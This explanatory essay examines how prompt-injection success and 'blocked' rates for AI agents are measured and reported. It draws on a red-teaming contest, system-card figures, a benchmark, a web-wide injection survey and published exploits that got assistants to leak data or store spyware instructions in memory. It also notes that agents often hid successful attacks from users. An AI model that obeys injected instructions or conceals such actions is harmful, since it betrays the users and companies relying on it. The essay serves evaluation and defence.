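The contestants knew more than most outsiders would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their attack would appear, and they knew which tool call, with which arguments, would count as a success. Someone attacking the office assistant by email would have to guess what the employee had asked for, which tools the assistant has, and what the price list is called. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off any filters that normally run alongside their models.

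In other ways, the contest restricted the attackers. Each scenario replayed a fixed conversation, put the attack in one place, and let the agent work only until its next reply to the user. This gave every contestant the same starting point and probably made attempts quicker. But contestants couldn't send a second email that built on the agent's response to the first, and could only start again with a new attack.

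| Feature of the contest | Likely effect on the attack success rate, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Contestants saw the conversation and the target action | Raises it |
| Companies' filters were off | Raises it |
| Most models ran without extended thinking | Depends on the model |
| The attacker had one message and the agent had one turn | Lowers it |
| The agent usually had to hide the attack as well | Lowers it |
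| The average includes unskilled contestants | Lowers it, compared with a skilled attacker |

The last two rows of the table suggest that Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. They base that claim on how much information the contestants had. A better attacker can also break far more of the scenarios, as GPT-Red did when OpenAI ran it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of them. Dziemian and colleagues' advice against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments is better supported.

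### One family of models, several rates

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for known injections, and OpenAI added results for GPT-Red's attacks in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the August figures. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which gives results for the same three models on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. All the figures are failure rates, so lower is better.

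| Test | What the rate counts | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known injections, connectors (links to outside services) | Attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Known injections, search and function calls | Attacks | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Red, direct | Attempts | 0.05% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-Red, indirect | Attempts | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, indirect | Attackers who succeed within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

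Someone who wanted to praise Sol could quote 0.05%, and a competitor could quote 20.0%. Both figures can be correct, because the tests differ in several ways:

- The 0.05% is for direct injections, while the Gray Swan benchmark contains only indirect ones.
- OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so Sol had practised against that attacker.
- OpenAI divides GPT-Red's successes by all its queries to the model, including early drafts that failed. The Gray Swan benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on several models.
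- The 20.0% is for 15 attempts. On a single attempt, 3.1% of the Gray Swan attacks worked on Sol.
- Anthropic tested Sol through OpenAI's public service, which may have had extra safeguards.
- OpenAI tested its own model, while Anthropic tested a competitor's.

The closest match is between the success rates of GPT-Red's indirect attacks (3.77%) and single Gray Swan attempts (3.1%). OpenAI says its indirect scenarios resemble the Arena's. But even these figures are probably close by coincidence, since one attacker invented new attacks and the other replayed a selection of old ones.

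The order of the three models changes as well. Luna is the most resistant to GPT-Red's indirect attacks and by far the least resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark. The counting may explain part of this. If Luna's weaknesses are spread over many scenarios and Sol's are concentrated in a few, 15 attempts would break Luna more often even if single attempts worked equally well on both. The GPT-Red figures are also close enough that chance could have affected their order. In any case, a company that chose Luna, the cheapest model, because of its 2.94% would be taking a risk that this figure doesn't measure.

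The Arena's data show that the choice of attacks can greatly change a model's failure rate even when the scenarios stay the same. After the contest, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 45%, and Opus 4.5's rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. Gemini had been the weakest model in the contest, but on the replayed attacks it did better than two others, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

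### The configuration and the damage

A model's published rate rarely describes a product people use. The Arena tested models without their usual filters, and the office assistant adds its own system prompt, tools and gate. Even a single setting can change the rate. The replayed attacks worked on the model Kimi K2 35% of the time without extended thinking and 30% with it. A company can use a system card to decide which models to try, but it still has to test the assistant it builds.

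The tested model may change too. OpenAI warns that the figures for older models in its card come from recent snapshots and may differ from those published at launch. A blocked rate that is a few months old may therefore come from a different system than the one a customer is using.

Counting successes also gives every successful attack equal weight, however much damage it does. In one Arena scenario, the attack gets an email assistant to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read. In others, it might get a coding agent to insert a back door into a company's software. In a related criticism of the DARPA tests, McHugh suggested that the sponsors might have learned more if the laboratory had classified attacks by the damage they could do.

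A few damaging attacks that succeed can matter more than hundreds of minor ones that are blocked. Suppose that 590 of the 600 attacks on the office assistant would cost the company $100 each if they worked, and the other ten would cost $100,000 each. If only two attacks succeed and both are among those ten, the blocked rate is 99.7%. But all 600 attacks would have cost $1,059,000 and the two that succeeded cost $200,000, so the defences prevented only 81% of the damage.

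### What is on the public web

Evidence from outside the laboratory could show how real attacks differ from those in a suite. Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers searched for known injection patterns, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. They found harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI agents, attempts to keep agents away from a site or to influence search results, and some malicious attacks.

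Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it mostly found individual website authors running experiments or pranks, without the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages contained commands meant to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these simple injections were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

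This suggests that a suite of strong attacks gives a more pessimistic result for an agent that browses ordinary websites than today's web would. But the 32% is a relative increase, and without the underlying counts it could mean a handful of extra pages or thousands. Google's search also had two large gaps. It looked for known patterns, so it would tend to miss new ones, and it left social media, where people have seen injections, for a later study. False positives were a problem too, because many of the pages that contain injections are research papers and articles about them.

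A web archive also contains no private email. Someone who wants a particular company's price list has no reason to publish the attack on a website, so this kind of count is least likely to include the attackers who are most dangerous to the office assistant.

The evidence that commercial agents have had real weaknesses is better. Dziemian and colleagues cite several demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who used injections to extract personal information through Microsoft Copilot and to plant spyware instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. He also found ways to exploit OpenAI's browsing agent Operator and the coding agent Devin. These cases show that attacks can work outside a simulation, but not how often criminals try them or how often they fail, because a researcher publishes the attack that worked and usually leaves out the number of attempts before it.

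### What a log of blocked attempts leaves out

The company's own gate log provides some field evidence. Suppose the September log shows 40 blocked messages and nobody has reported a theft. A manager might conclude that there were 40 attacks and the gate stopped them all.

We can't calculate the gate catch rate from the log, because the denominator includes an unknown number of missed attacks and the log labels only the attacks that the gate recognised. If the assistant read a hostile email and ignored it, there was no harmful call to block. If the gate missed a harmful call, the log shows an ordinary message with an attachment, like hundreds of legitimate ones.

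A company can't rely on employees to report thefts. In most successful attacks in the Arena, the agent's final answer to the user showed no sign of the attack. An employee who receives a good summary of her mail has no reason to look through the assistant's tool calls, and a company that discovers a leak months later may never connect it to an email.

Trends in the log are also ambiguous. If the number of blocked messages falls from 40 to 10 a month, attackers may have lost interest, the model may have become better at ignoring them, or the gate may have stopped detecting them. The broken gate that read the wrong field, for example, would have logged no attacks.

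The company can learn more by planting attacks in the live system. For example, it can send its assistant a hostile email from an outside account it controls, asking for a dummy file, and check whether the file arrives. This tests the real configuration, including any settings not copied to the test environment, but only against attacks the company thought to send.

The company can also estimate how many real attacks it missed by comparing two detectors, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose an input filter flags 40 hostile emails in a month, and a separate review of all the stored mail finds 30, of which 24 are among the filter's 40. The review found 24 of the filter's 40 emails, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hostile emails, then

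Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The filter and the review together found 46 different emails, so about four escaped both. The estimate assumes that the review finds emails the filter missed as easily as those it caught. Subtle attacks are likely to escape both, so the true number is probably higher. A person also has to confirm that the flagged emails are hostile, because a security newsletter that quotes an injection can set off either detector.

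### What a rate does support

The company's 98% supports narrower claims that require no assumptions about real attackers. It shows that 588 particular attacks failed on a particular version of the assistant. If the same attacks fail again after an update, the update hasn't made the assistant vulnerable to them, at least as far as the number of runs can show.

A blocked rate is also useful for comparing two versions on the same attacks, since any oddity in the suite affects both. But the better version may not do better on other attacks. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on programs that pick out words in speech, who used test collections mainly to compare techniques. Moshier found that switching collections changed the results, which became stable only when the collection was much larger.

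The Arena results give some reason to trust large differences between models. The Claude models were the most resistant both in the contest and on the replayed attacks, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. Small differences are less reliable, as the changing order of Sol, Terra and Luna shows.

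A successful attack supports the firmest conclusion. If one email gets the price list out of a faithful copy of the assistant, the assistant is vulnerable, however unusual the email is and however many others failed. Likewise, contestants in the Arena broke all 13 models, which remains true even if critics dispute the 0.5% and 8.5% figures.

Blocked attacks are more informative if they have already beaten strong defences. The organisers collected 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Resisting a set of attacks like those 44 would be much better evidence of the office assistant's robustness than resisting attacks that had only fooled weak models.

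### What an outsider needs to know

A customer who reads "98% blocked" can't check which of these conclusions it supports unless the company explains how it got the figure.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The date and the full configuration, including which gates were on | The product may have changed, or the test may have covered only the model |
| Who wrote the attacks, and how the testers selected them | Attacks chosen because they work raise the rate, and easy ones lower it |
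| Whether the attacker could adapt, what it could see and how many tries it had | One try with a fixed email is a much weaker test than 200 with feedback |
| Whether anyone trained the model or tuned the gate on these attacks | The result may not extend to other attacks |
| What counted as a success, and how often the judge was wrong | Requiring concealment, for example, can cut the success rate by more than half |
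| Successes, valid attempts and broken runs, by scenario and type of harm | An average can hide one scenario that always fails |
| The benign completion rate | A system that refuses everything also blocks every attack |
| Who ran the test and who paid for it | A seller and its competitor have opposite interests |

For the office assistant, the disclosure might read:

In October 2026, we ran 600 prewritten injections, 20 in each of 30 scenarios, against the current release with all gates on. We wrote the attacks ourselves, and the developers who tune the gate had seen them. Twelve attacks succeeded (2%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 6.2% after allowing for similarity among attacks in the same scenario). Five sent out the price list and seven moved a meeting. The model tried 60 harmful actions, and the gate stopped 48. Without attacks, the assistant finished 93 of 100 legitimate tasks. A program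 that could see the gate's decisions and revise its attacks succeeded in 12 of the 30 scenarios, with up to 200 tries in each.

A customer would learn from this that the assistant stops most crude attacks, but that a determined attacker with inside knowledge has a good chance of getting through. A customer told only that 98% of attacks were blocked would infer the first point but not the second.

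AI companies vary in how much they disclose. VentureBeat compared their publications early in 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card gave benchmark scores but no attack success rates by type of agent or number of attempts. Google's Gemini 3 card described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 separate direct from indirect attacks, but they are averages over attempts, so they don't show how many scenarios GPT-Red broke.

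NIST's draft practices call for error bars like the interval above, and CAISI says security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers look for new methods and tailor them to each target. Reports should therefore date each blocked rate, and readers should give less weight to older rates.

Publishing the attacks would let outsiders check the result, but it would also help attackers and might put the suite into future models' training data. The Arena's organisers reached a reasonable compromise by publishing the test software without most of the attacks and releasing 95 that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models, the British and American institutes received all the attacks, and other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark. A company selling an office assistant could similarly let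 an independent tester run its private suite and publish the counts.
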